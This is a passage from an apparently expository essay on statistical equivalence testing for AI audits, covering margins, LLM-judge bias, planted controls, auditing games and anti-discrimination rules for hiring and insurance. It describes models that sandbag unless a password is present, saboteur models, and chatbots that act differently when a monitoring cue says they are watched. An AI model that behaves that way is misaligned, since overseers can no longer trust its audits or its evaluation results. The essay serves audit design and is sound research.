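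A sceptic could object that five points is more than a quarter of the gap for specialist knowledge, which the study's own results put at only 19.2 points. The study also calls the margin pre-specified, which is hard to reconcile with a justification taken from its results. The number of passes looks too high as well, because the unpaired test the study describes would pass no more than about a third of the pairs at ±3, given the reported spread of scores. More fundamentally, a large gap between the best chatbots and the rest does not show whether five points matter to a user choosing among the rest.

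### Using the model's own variation

A language model's usual inconsistency is not enough reason to treat any smaller effect as negligible. For example, the medical agent that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested disagreed with itself in 8.7 percent of comparisons, but that alone does not justify a margin of 8.7 percentage points.

This confuses variation in individual outcomes with a change in the average. Rerunning a model changes individual outcomes in both directions but does not change the expected average. A two-percentage-point average effect adds 20,000 harmful answers per million requests, however inconsistent the model is. The rule would also reward inconsistency. In the same study, the least consistent model would get a margin more than nine times as wide as the most consistent one. Run-to-run variation affects how much data an auditor needs, but it is not a reason to tolerate a larger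 effect.

Variation in the measurement itself is a somewhat better basis for the margin. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a language model would do on each word, beyond what the model's own confidence revealed. He scored each probe by a correlation and tested whether a simple linear probe did as well as a more flexible one. Across ten models, the two were equivalent within ±0.03. He set this margin at twice 0.015 because the score changed by less than 0.015 depending on which of a model's three best layers the probe read.

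That shows that 0.03 is close to the limit of what the measurement can resolve, but not that it is unimportant, and Carmichael does not explain the doubling. His results offer a stronger argument. In his controlled set, models that keep the signal have scores of at least 0.208 and models that lose it have scores of at most 0.106, so a difference of 0.03 could not move a model from one group to the other.

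The verdict also applies only to probes with matched settings. When Carmichael tuned the flexible probe separately, it beat the linear one by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models he lists as keeping the signal.

### Legal thresholds and conventions

One advantage of a legal threshold, such as the four-fifths rule for hiring or Colorado's five points for insurers, is that neither the developer nor the auditor chose it. But these thresholds apply to differences in outcomes between groups, and a model can use race directly while keeping those differences small. A regulator may also intend a threshold to trigger an investigation, not to mark how much discrimination it considers harmless. Meeting the threshold is good evidence that a model complies with that rule, but not that it does not rely on the forbidden input. Thresholds for hiring or insurance also don't help in choosing a margin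 for monitoring cues.

Convention is an even weaker basis for choosing a margin, because machine learning lacks the decades of experience that support the 80 to 125 percent range for generic drugs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives typical margins of 0.01 for responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.05 for standardized effects. Such values make papers easier to compare, but a sceptic can ask why an effect of 0.009 should be harmless in a particular use.

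Some researchers defend a margin by showing that it is stricter than a rule of thumb. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model that adjusts the sound of music with a larger one, using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The margin was 0.25 points, and the common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed 0.44. The 90 percent interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the model passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.2. Being stricter than a lenient rule does not show that a difference of 0.25 points is too small for listeners to care about. The rule also allows a wider margin when raters disagree more.

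Researchers may also set a margin in a protocol without explaining it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, compared software agents that write a plan first with agents that start work immediately. In their internal protocol, they set a margin of ten percentage points in the success rate. They acknowledge that their archive contains no rationale for it based on deployment costs or statistical power. Because they fixed the margin in advance, a sceptic should accept that they did not fit it to the results, but would still need a reason to believe that a ten-point difference is unimportant. The omission did little damage here, because the test would have failed at any margin below about 19 points. The estimated difference was 10.0 points in favour of starting immediately.

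### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

If no margin is convincing, the auditor can report the exclusion bound and leave the verdict to others, as Ferrara (2026) chose to do in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. His measure was the probability that a model gives a higher score to an altered run than to an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50 percent. Over 11,216 paired trials, the result was about 50.07 percent.

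With so many trials, Ferrara saw no point in a significance test, and an ordinary equivalence test would have required him to pick a margin. He therefore inverted the equivalence test and calculated the smallest margin that the data support:

bound = estimate − 0.5 + *z* × SE,

where *z* is again 1.645. The bound was below 0.15 percentage points. In his view, this takes the choice of margin out of the researcher's hands and tells readers how large the effect could be. The formula works when the estimate is above 0.5. In general, the auditor should use the size of the deviation in either direction, which for the monitoring cue gives 0.5 + 0.94 = 1.44 points.

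Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report the same kind of bound in a study of what happens when a newer version replaces a language model that scores research proposals. Because they took their margins from the data, they say only which effects the data rule out and do not claim equivalence. They treat a result as inconclusive if its bound is larger than any margin a researcher could defend.

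In one of their comparisons, giving the old and new versions the same background facts changed the gap between the two versions' scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a bound of 0.143 from 128 proposals. Another comparison tested whether pointing out known defects would close the gap. The estimate was similar in size (−0.082), but the bound was 0.427 because there were only 33 proposals. A reader who had decided beforehand to tolerate 0.2 standard deviations could accept the first result as equivalence but not the second.

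The two positions are compatible, although Ferrara claims slightly too much. Inverting the test removes the margin from the calculation, but whoever decides whether to use the model must still choose one. Every audit with a finite interval produces some bound. The chatbot copy that was trained to misbehave has a bound of about 34 points, and nobody would approve it as "equivalent within 34 points".

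A bound is still useful because readers can compare it with their own margin or work out what it means in practice. For the example chatbot, a bound of 1.44 points means at most 14,400 extra harmful answers per million requests. Readers also need the estimate, because a bound of 1.44 can come from a rough measurement of an effect near zero or a precise measurement of an effect of 1.3 points. More data would probably shrink the bound a good deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

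The bound also covers only the outcome the auditor measured. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial he could score, so the answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs exactly 50 percent of the time. But the model's confidence in that answer distinguished them 64.7 percent of the time.

### Moving the margin after seeing the data

Suppose the true effect of the cue is three points and the agreed margin is two. With 2,000 pairs and a discordance rate of 6.5 percent, the chatbot would pass fewer than one in 1,000 audits. If the auditor is allowed to widen the margin to five points after a failure, the chatbot would pass about 97 percent of the time.

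The statement "the effect is below five points" would be true in this example. In general, the bound from a 90 percent interval of this kind falls below the true effect in at most 5 percent of audits, so any claim that the effect is smaller than a margin at or above the bound is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. But passing no longer shows that the effect is acceptable, because the agreed limit was two points.

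The statistical protection also disappears if the auditor picks the error rate after seeing the data, such as by switching from 5 to 10 percent to get a narrower bound. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops TOST-E, a version of TOST for margins that depend on the data. TOST-E calculates a likelihood ratio as the evidence against each half of the null hypothesis and uses the smaller of the two. The paper also plots equivalence curves, which give a margin for every error rate. Such methods can keep the test valid when the margin or error rate is chosen after seeing the data, but they cannot show that an effect as large as the chosen margin is harmless.

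An auditor who expects disagreement about the margin can name several in advance (say one, two and five points), give a reason for each, and report the result at all of them.

### Rare outcomes and direction

A margin that looks strict can be loose when the outcome is rare. If the chatbot complies with only 0.5 percent of harmful requests when the monitoring cue is present, a margin of two percentage points lets it comply with almost 2.5 percent when the cue is absent, nearly five times as many. A relative margin avoids this problem but can require a very large sample. If the auditor tolerates an increase of one fifth over the 0.5 percent rate, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. Even if only 1 percent of pairs were discordant, the auditor would need about 86,000 pairs to test it.

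In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) took the base rate into account when choosing a margin. They tested whether professional translators marked as many errors in documents stitched together from different translation systems as in coherent ones. Their margin was 0.5 errors per annotation, which they describe as roughly 20 percent of the usual 2.3. If the usual number had been 0.4, the same margin would have allowed the count to more than double.

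A relative margin, by contrast, allows large absolute differences when the outcome is common. If the compliance rate is 50 percent, a relative margin of one fifth allows a difference of ten percentage points, or 100,000 answers per million requests. The absolute difference is usually the better measure of harm, and the ratio is better for judging whether the model responds to the cue at all. An auditor who cares about both can require the model to meet an absolute margin and a relative one.

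The auditor must also decide whether to limit the effect in one direction or both. For race, a two-sided margin is the natural choice, because favouring either group is reliance. For a monitoring cue, a one-sided test is defensible, but it is easy to test the wrong direction. A chatbot that behaves well only when it is watched complies less often when the cue is present, so showing that the cue does not raise compliance by two percentage points does not rule out this behaviour. A two-point margin in the other direction is also uninformative if compliance is only 0.5 percent without the cue, because the cue then cannot lower it by two points.

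The two limits need not be equal. If hidden misbehaviour is the greater worry, an auditor might allow the cue to raise compliance by up to two points but lower it by only half a point.

### Small changes that add up

Developers often replace models, and small differences can add up if they test each new version only against the last. If each version may differ from its predecessor by just under two points, the fifth replacement can differ from the original by almost ten, even if every test gives the correct result. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials *biocreep*. Each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was tested against, until the latest may be little better than a placebo.

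Zhang and Yang warn that their bounds do not limit effects that accumulate slowly in this way. Ten points is the worst case, in which every change goes in the same direction. If each change were two points in a random direction, the typical total after five would be about 4.5 points. In Zhang and Yang's comparisons, one new version scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than its predecessor, and another scored them 0.73 standard deviations more strictly. But an auditor should not count on changes cancelling out, particularly if the developer selects new versions partly for how well they do in monitored tests.

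Dividing the two points among five replacements would leave 0.4 points for each, so each test would need 25 times as many pairs. Keeping the reference fixed requires fewer pairs. To show non-reliance, the auditor can run the paired prompts on every new version and compare the forbidden input's effect with zero, so the same two-point margin applies each time. To show that a new version treats people as the approved one did, the auditor should compare it with the version that first passed, and should store that version's outputs in case the provider withdraws it.

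## Showing that the audit could have detected reliance

Even with a well-chosen margin, a model can pass an equivalence test because the auditor was careless. Suppose a bug in the auditor's template leaves the monitoring cue out of both versions of every prompt. The two versions are then identical, so with 2,000 pairs and a discordance rate of 6.5 percent, the chatbot would pass at ±2 points about 94 percent of the time, however strongly it reacts to the cue. An auditor who was trying to prove reliance would have a reason to look for the bug, because it would hide the effect of the cue.

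Noise that only widens the confidence interval does not help a model pass. The dangerous faults, such as a weak cue or a careless scoring rule, shrink the measured difference. In the extreme case, if the auditor labeled answers by flipping a coin, the expected difference would be zero whatever the chatbot did. With 2,000 pairs the interval would be too wide to pass, but with about 10,700 the chatbot would pass 80 percent of the time, so collecting more data would make a pass more likely despite the fault. A pass is good evidence only if the audit could have detected a difference as large as the margin. Drug regulators call this ability assay sensitivity.

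### An imperfect judge

Auditors often use a second language model, the *judge*, to label thousands of answers as good or bad. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it clears. If the true share of bad answers is *p*, the judge reports a share of

sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*.

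If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of the prompts, the first term on the right cancels when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of bad answers and clears 90 percent of good ones. If a fifth of the answers are bad, it labels 88 percent of all answers correctly. It still multiplies true differences by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, so a true difference of two points appears as 1.4. In the example with 2,000 pairs, the 90 percent interval reached 1.44 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2.05, so the chatbot no longer passes at ±2.

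If such a judge made its mistakes independently on each answer, at least 18 percent of pairs would look discordant. A discordance rate of 6.5 percent would suggest that it tends to make the same mistake on both answers in a pair.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for the judge's errors with a formula from disease screening. For a single set of answers, it is

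corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The auditor has to estimate the judge's two accuracies from answers that people have also labelled, and Lee and colleagues widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. The interval widens only slightly when the judge has the same error rates on both versions and the audit finds a small effect. With 50 good and 50 bad labelled answers, the upper limit in the example rises from 2.05 to about 2.10.

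### When the judge's errors depend on the cue

The judge may not be equally accurate on both versions. A chatbot that has read a monitoring cue might write more cautious answers, and the judge might find those harder to classify. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, works out the consequences. For each version, the judge's net error is

*b* = false-positive rate × (1 − *p*) − false-negative rate × *p*,

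and the observed difference is wrong by the *b* of one version minus the *b* of the other. High overall accuracy does not make these two errors equal.

A small change in the judge's accuracy can hide a violation. Suppose the chatbot complies with 20 percent of harmful requests without the cue and 17 percent with it. If the judge's false-positive rate is 10 percent without the cue and 12.5 percent with it, the measured compliance rate is 24 percent in both cases. Testing more prompts would not reveal the three-point difference.

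Crayton tested an automatic scorer for detecting unsupported claims in six models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 score was 0.916. F1 combines the share of bad answers that the scorer catches with the share of answers it flags that are actually bad, and 1 is perfect. Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six kinds of prompt. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to a more careful rater, itself a language model. The scorer exaggerated this difference, but a seven-point error in the other direction could have hidden a real one.

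The auditor can correct each version separately, but this takes a lot of labelled data. Crayton did this for another pair of prompts, with 48 labelled answers for each, and got a corrected difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In the chatbot audit, 50 good and 50 bad labelled answers for each version would leave a standard error of about seven points however many prompts the auditor ran, according to the variance formula of Lee and colleagues. Even if the estimated difference were exactly zero, people would have to label about 7,000 answers for it to pass at ±2, or 5,700 with the best split between good and bad. The whole audit has only 4,000 answers, so labelling all of them would be less work.

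Calibrating the judge once and applying the same correction to both sides can reverse the result of a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for a comparison between two models. On biology questions, one judge's factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by this factor, so the error grows as the factor shrinks.

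Fiedler advises checking whether the interval for the difference between the two factors includes zero, and warns that this is necessary but not sufficient. A small calibration sample will usually show no difference in the judge's accuracy, just as a small audit will usually show no reliance. Even the range from 2.6 to 33.3 percent in Crayton's sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Crayton recommends setting a tolerance for the judge's effect on the comparison in advance and testing it on matched cases. To claim that the judge is neutral, the auditor must use an equivalence test here too.

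Two precautions take little effort. The auditor can remove the cue from what the judge reads, although an answer may still mention it. The auditor should also estimate the judge's accuracy on answers like those in the audit. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on a sample chosen to contain difficult answers.

### Planting a known effect

Checking the judge tests only one part of the audit. To test the whole audit, a separate team can train copies of the chatbot to react to the cue to different degrees and measure how strongly each one reacts. The team gives the auditor these positive controls together with untouched copies, without revealing which is which. The auditor runs the same audit on every copy and reports how often it detected the reacting copies at each strength.

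As in heart-rhythm studies, the controls should include effects near the margin. Training may not produce an effect of exactly the desired size, but the team can dilute a strong one. If a copy reacts by 30 points and the original does not react, sending a random fifteenth of the prompt pairs to the copy and the rest to the original gives an average effect of two points. People should label the answers used to measure the copy's effect. The judge with the factor of 0.7 would measure a 30-point effect as 21 points, so a team that relied on it would not discover the shrinkage.

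The table shows how often a chatbot would pass at ±2 points, with 2,000 pairs and a discordance rate of 6.5 percent.

| True effect | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge, uncorrected | Imperfect judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 94% | 94% | 58% |
| 1 point | 54% | 74% | 32% |
| 2 points | 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 3 points | below 0.1% | 3% | 0.2% |

With the uncorrected judge, copies with a two-point effect pass 28 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. In 20 blind runs, the auditor would expect five or six wrong passes instead of one. Correcting for the judge restores the 5 percent limit, but a chatbot with no reaction to the cue then passes only 58 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the auditor needs about 2,840 pairs, compared with 1,392 with a perfect judge.

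A few successful runs are weak evidence of sensitivity. The auditor needs 59 runs without a wrong pass to show with 95 percent confidence that the audit passes a copy with a three-point effect less than 5 percent of the time. The untouched copies also matter, because an audit that never passes anything would catch every control.

A difference that nobody planted can sometimes serve as the control. Ternovtsii and Bilak use their standard router this way. It fell just outside the margin, which is reasonable evidence that their measurements could detect a difference of about the size that mattered, although this is a single case.

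### Auditing games

Researchers who look for hidden behaviour in language models use positive controls in *auditing games*, where one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed these games as a way to validate audits. In its game, three of the four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward.

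Human teams cannot play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced them. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13 percent of attempts. Running many such agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent. A different agent, which builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs.

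The two agents played different games, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but it should be easier to test for a specified behaviour, as an auditor of reliance does, than to find an unspecified one. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in which a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model rarely found it. Someone who suspected that the model relied on the user's employer could have tested this with paired prompts.

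Games with different planted behaviours have had opposite results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor with an automated assistant classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the assistant flagged only one saboteur. It had collected incriminating conversations with the other two, but these made little difference to the averages over about 2,100 transcripts.

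The UK AI Security Institute's auditors did much worse against models that hid their behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' activations, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They judged only one model fit for deployment, and it was one of the two underperformers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

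One of those passwords was two-space indentation in the descriptions of the model's tools. The model underperformed at hacking tasks with the usual four spaces and performed normally with two. A paired test of indentation would have revealed this, but an auditor would have had little reason to run one. The planted effects also had to be at least ten points, so detecting them would be weak evidence that an audit could detect effects near a two-point margin.

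### Is planted reliance easier to find?

Some evidence suggests that a planted behaviour is easier to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas behaviour that emerges on its own may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues got their saboteur models to make incriminating statements by writing the start of an answer for them, but suspect that this may work only because of how they trained the models.

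AuditBench shows how much an audit's success rate can depend on how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours by several methods, making 56 models, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. When the models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, followed by a milder form of training not to confess, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on average. When they had learned it from example conversations, followed by a stronger form of that training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent. On these harder models, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat. An audit validated only on the easier models would have looked more than twice as sensitive as one validated only on the harder models.

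Planted behaviour can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, and an auditor could not catch them by reading their reasoning. The researchers think that models that come to underperform by accident could be easier to detect. Models that plan to underperform could also be easier to detect if they reveal the plan, or harder if they adapt to the audit.

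The objection is strong against audits that search for traces of a behaviour inside a model or try to get the model to report it, but weaker against audits that use paired prompts. A cue that changes compliance on two percent of the auditor's requests produces the same expected difference whether a red team trained the model to respond to the cue or the model learned to do so in ordinary training.

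Planted reliance and reliance from ordinary training can affect different requests. A team that plants reliance usually makes sure it shows up on the audit's prompts. Suppose ordinary training has produced a 20-point effect on only one kind of request, which makes up a tenth of real use but does not appear in the audit. The average effect is two points in real use and zero in the audit. The auditor could detect the reliance in every control, at every strength, and still pass this chatbot.

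Grading the controls by strength therefore shows how small an effect the audit can detect on the prompts it contains, but not whether it contains the right prompts. To reduce this uncertainty, the team that plants the behaviour can use records of real use to choose where it appears, without telling the auditor. The team can also plant the behaviour with several training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which method best represents future models, so it seems wise to report the lowest detection rate rather than the average. Earlier versions of the model that relied on the input without anyone intending it would be even better controls, if the developer has kept them.

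### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a change that should make no difference. For the monitoring cue, the auditor can do as Yang and colleagues did and add an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "This page uses a standard layout for all readers." In an equivalence audit, this also guards against effects that cancel out. Suppose that learning about the monitoring lowers compliance by three points, but adding any sentence raises it by three. Comparing the prompt containing the cue with the original prompt would then show no effect, but comparing it with the prompt containing the irrelevant sentence would show the three-point drop.

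To rule this out, an auditor should require both comparisons to stay within the margin. If the irrelevant sentence has a clear effect, the auditor should find out whether the model or the judge is responding to it, and only then interpret the main result.

Untouched or harmlessly altered models are negative controls for the whole audit. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, some benign models had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. By the end of the first phase, the auditors were more than 90 percent confident that each of the three benign models was underperforming on purpose. Without those models, the auditors' suspicion of one model that really was underperforming would have looked like a success.

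### Did the model read the cue?

A chatbot may behave the same way with and without a monitoring cue because it never noticed the cue. It may also suspect monitoring in both versions, which would hide its reaction to being monitored. Asking it afterwards whether anyone was monitoring the conversation can show that it recognizes the cue when asked, but not that it noticed the cue while answering.

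A model may recognize evaluations when asked far more often than it mentions them unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, while Opus 4.5 did so in 11.0 percent. Opus 4.6 may have noticed evaluations more often without saying so, or it may only have been better at answering the question.

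Donnelly and colleagues built a positive control for this problem, a model that signals when it has recognized an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning, while still putting the symbol in its answers. Someone who knows what the symbol means can therefore tell, for each prompt, whether the model seems to have recognized a test.

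How often the model uses the symbol depends strongly on what it is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5 percent of answers by default and in 94 percent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. When the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1 percent of answers on every benchmark in that comparison. Without either statement, the model relied mostly on whether the questions looked like exam questions. It used the symbol in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but in 2.6 percent of answers to StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

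The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations, using three families of methods that used no information about its meaning. They scored each method by how often it ranked a run with the symbol above a run without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the best position in the text, the best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one of these benchmarks all three scored close to 0.5. On another benchmark, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97, so a method could score well there without detecting any awareness of being tested.

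An auditor therefore cannot yet rely on these methods to confirm that a chatbot registered a cue. The § model can show that an explicit statement registers on a given kind of prompt, but a missing symbol is hard to interpret. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks with tools, the symbol appeared in only 6 percent of answers even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The model may not have registered the announcement, or it may have registered it but failed to apply its training to an unfamiliar format. The same ambiguity affects any trained control, so the team supplying one has to confirm that it reacts on the audit's own prompts before anyone counts a miss against the audit.

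## Protected attributes in law and in audits of models

Most anti-discrimination rules require a company to look for unequal outcomes between groups. They seldom require it to prove that its model does not use a protected attribute such as race. If the company finds no difference in outcomes, it can usually stop, even if it had too few records to detect one reliably.

Suppose an insurer's model approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another. The gap is ten points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to 21.5 points. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of this ratio is

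√[(1 − 0.5)/50 + (1 − 0.6)/60] ≈ 0.129,

which gives a 90 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.03. The records are compatible with equal approval rates, but also with a rate that is a third lower in one group.

Permitted inputs may explain the gap, so it does not show that the model relies on group membership. But under most of the rules below, the insurer would never have to look for an explanation.

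### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies published guidelines on how employers select staff. If one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of another's, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer would have to show that its selection test was valid. Otherwise, they would generally not ask for proof of validity. Software developers have since applied this four-fifths rule to lending, housing and other uses, and the insurer's ratio of 0.83 passes it.

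Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal rule. The agencies that issued it called it a rule of thumb, and courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. An employer whose ratio of selection rates is above 0.8 can still face liability, and a lower ratio does not always establish a case, especially when the sample is small.

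The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the result would have been an adverse impact on men instead. The result also depends on how selective the firm is. Hiring 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants, a gap of half a percentage point, fails the rule, while hiring 90 and 73 percent, a gap of 17 points, passes.

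Chance alone can produce many failures of the four-fifths test when few applicants succeed. If a firm hires, on average, 2 percent of each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, one group's observed hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time.

Drug regulators also use 0.8 and its inverse, 1.25, as the limits for generic drugs. But a drug company has to fit the whole 90 percent confidence interval between them, while an employer only has to keep the estimate above 0.8. The insurer would fail the drug regulators' test because its interval reaches down to 0.67. If both groups had a true approval rate of 55 percent, the insurer would need about 280 applicants in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing.

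Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who build models to pass tests for differences in selection rates. Developers often run such a test, remove the inputs that contribute to the differences, and rebuild the model until it passes. A firm can also add well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group to its test data, or use a dataset so small that differences are unlikely to be statistically significant. If the true approval rates for two groups are 50 and 60 percent, a significance test with 100 applicants from each group will miss the difference about 70 percent of the time. A firm that can draw two such samples and report the better one will pass about 91 percent of the time.

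Developers usually know more than a court will, because their historical data include outcomes, such as how long each employee stayed. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to check whether a given score corresponds to the same outcomes in each group and whether predictions are equally accurate across groups. These checks can reveal unfairness that selection rates don't show. But they also need a margin for acceptable differences and enough data before a good result counts as evidence that the groups are alike in these respects.

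### Federal law and New York City's audits

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which means disproportionately harming one group through a practice that looks neutral. Reliance on race resembles disparate treatment, while the four-fifths rule concerns disparate impact.

In a disparate impact case against an employer, the person suing must first produce evidence of a disparity, usually statistical. The employer never has to prove that there is no disparity, but it must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

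Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing them to give this enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so job applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact. The order does not affect the prohibition on disparate treatment.

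New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur analysed, requires employers to publish audit results for their hiring tools. Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law sets no passing score, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law does not require confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them because the employer must also publish the number of applicants in each group.

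### Colorado's draft test for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using external consumer data, such as credit history or purchasing habits, in a way that unfairly discriminates. In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a statistical test for life insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*.

The insurer would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address. It would then fit a regression that predicts approval from the estimated group, with optional adjustments for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. Testing would continue to the next stage only if the difference for a group is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least five percentage points. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5 percent.

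Without the adjustments, the test statistic for the insurer with 50 and 60 approvals is

*z* = 0.10 / √[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.42,

which gives a p-value of about 0.155. Testing ends, although the observed gap is twice the draft's own threshold. With 200 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the p-value would be 0.044 and the insurer would have to continue. With 30 in each group, even 13 approvals against 20, a gap of 23 points, would not be significant. The draft does limit this advantage over time, because each year's test adds new applications to the old ones.

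The five-point threshold also applies to the estimated gap, not its confidence interval. With 2,000 applicants in each group, an estimated gap of 4.5 points would end the testing, even though the 90 percent interval would run from about 1.9 to 7.1 points. An insurer with approval rates of 55 percent in both groups would need about 1,700 applicants in each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is less than five points in either direction.

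Guessing race from names and addresses can shrink the observed gap further, as an imperfect judge does. Suppose there are only two groups, 80 percent of the people the method labels Black are Black, and 90 percent of those it labels white are white. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to approval, the observed gap is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 times the true one. A true gap of seven points then appears as 4.9, and testing ends. In practice, the mistakes may be related to approval, and the observed gap could then be too small or too large. The draft requires no check on the labels.

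In the next stage, the insurer fits two regressions with all its variables, one including each applicant's estimated race and one not, and compares the coefficients. If the coefficient of an external variable shows "any difference", the draft deems the variable and any model that uses it unfairly discriminatory. The coefficients will almost never be identical, so nearly every external variable would fail. A large insurer that reached this stage would therefore probably have to change its model, however harmless the variable was, while a small insurer could escape scrutiny despite a large gap. Huang and Hooker's test makes the same comparison but allows for uncertainty.

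Insurers would have to report the number of applications, the share in each estimated group and the difference in approval rates. The regulator could use these figures to calculate a rough confidence interval for this difference, at least before adjustments, and see which differences a clean result had ruled out.

Colorado had still not adopted a testing rule in October 2025, when its Division of Insurance reissued a waiver for life insurers. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excuses them from describing quantitative tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The Division expects later reports to include the tests.

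### New York's insurance letter

New York State comes closest to asking for proof that a model does not use a protected attribute. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on AI systems and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. A circular letter sets out how the regulator interprets the law but does not change it. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that insurers should, where possible, avoid a data source or model unless they can establish that it "does not use and is not based in any way on" a protected class.

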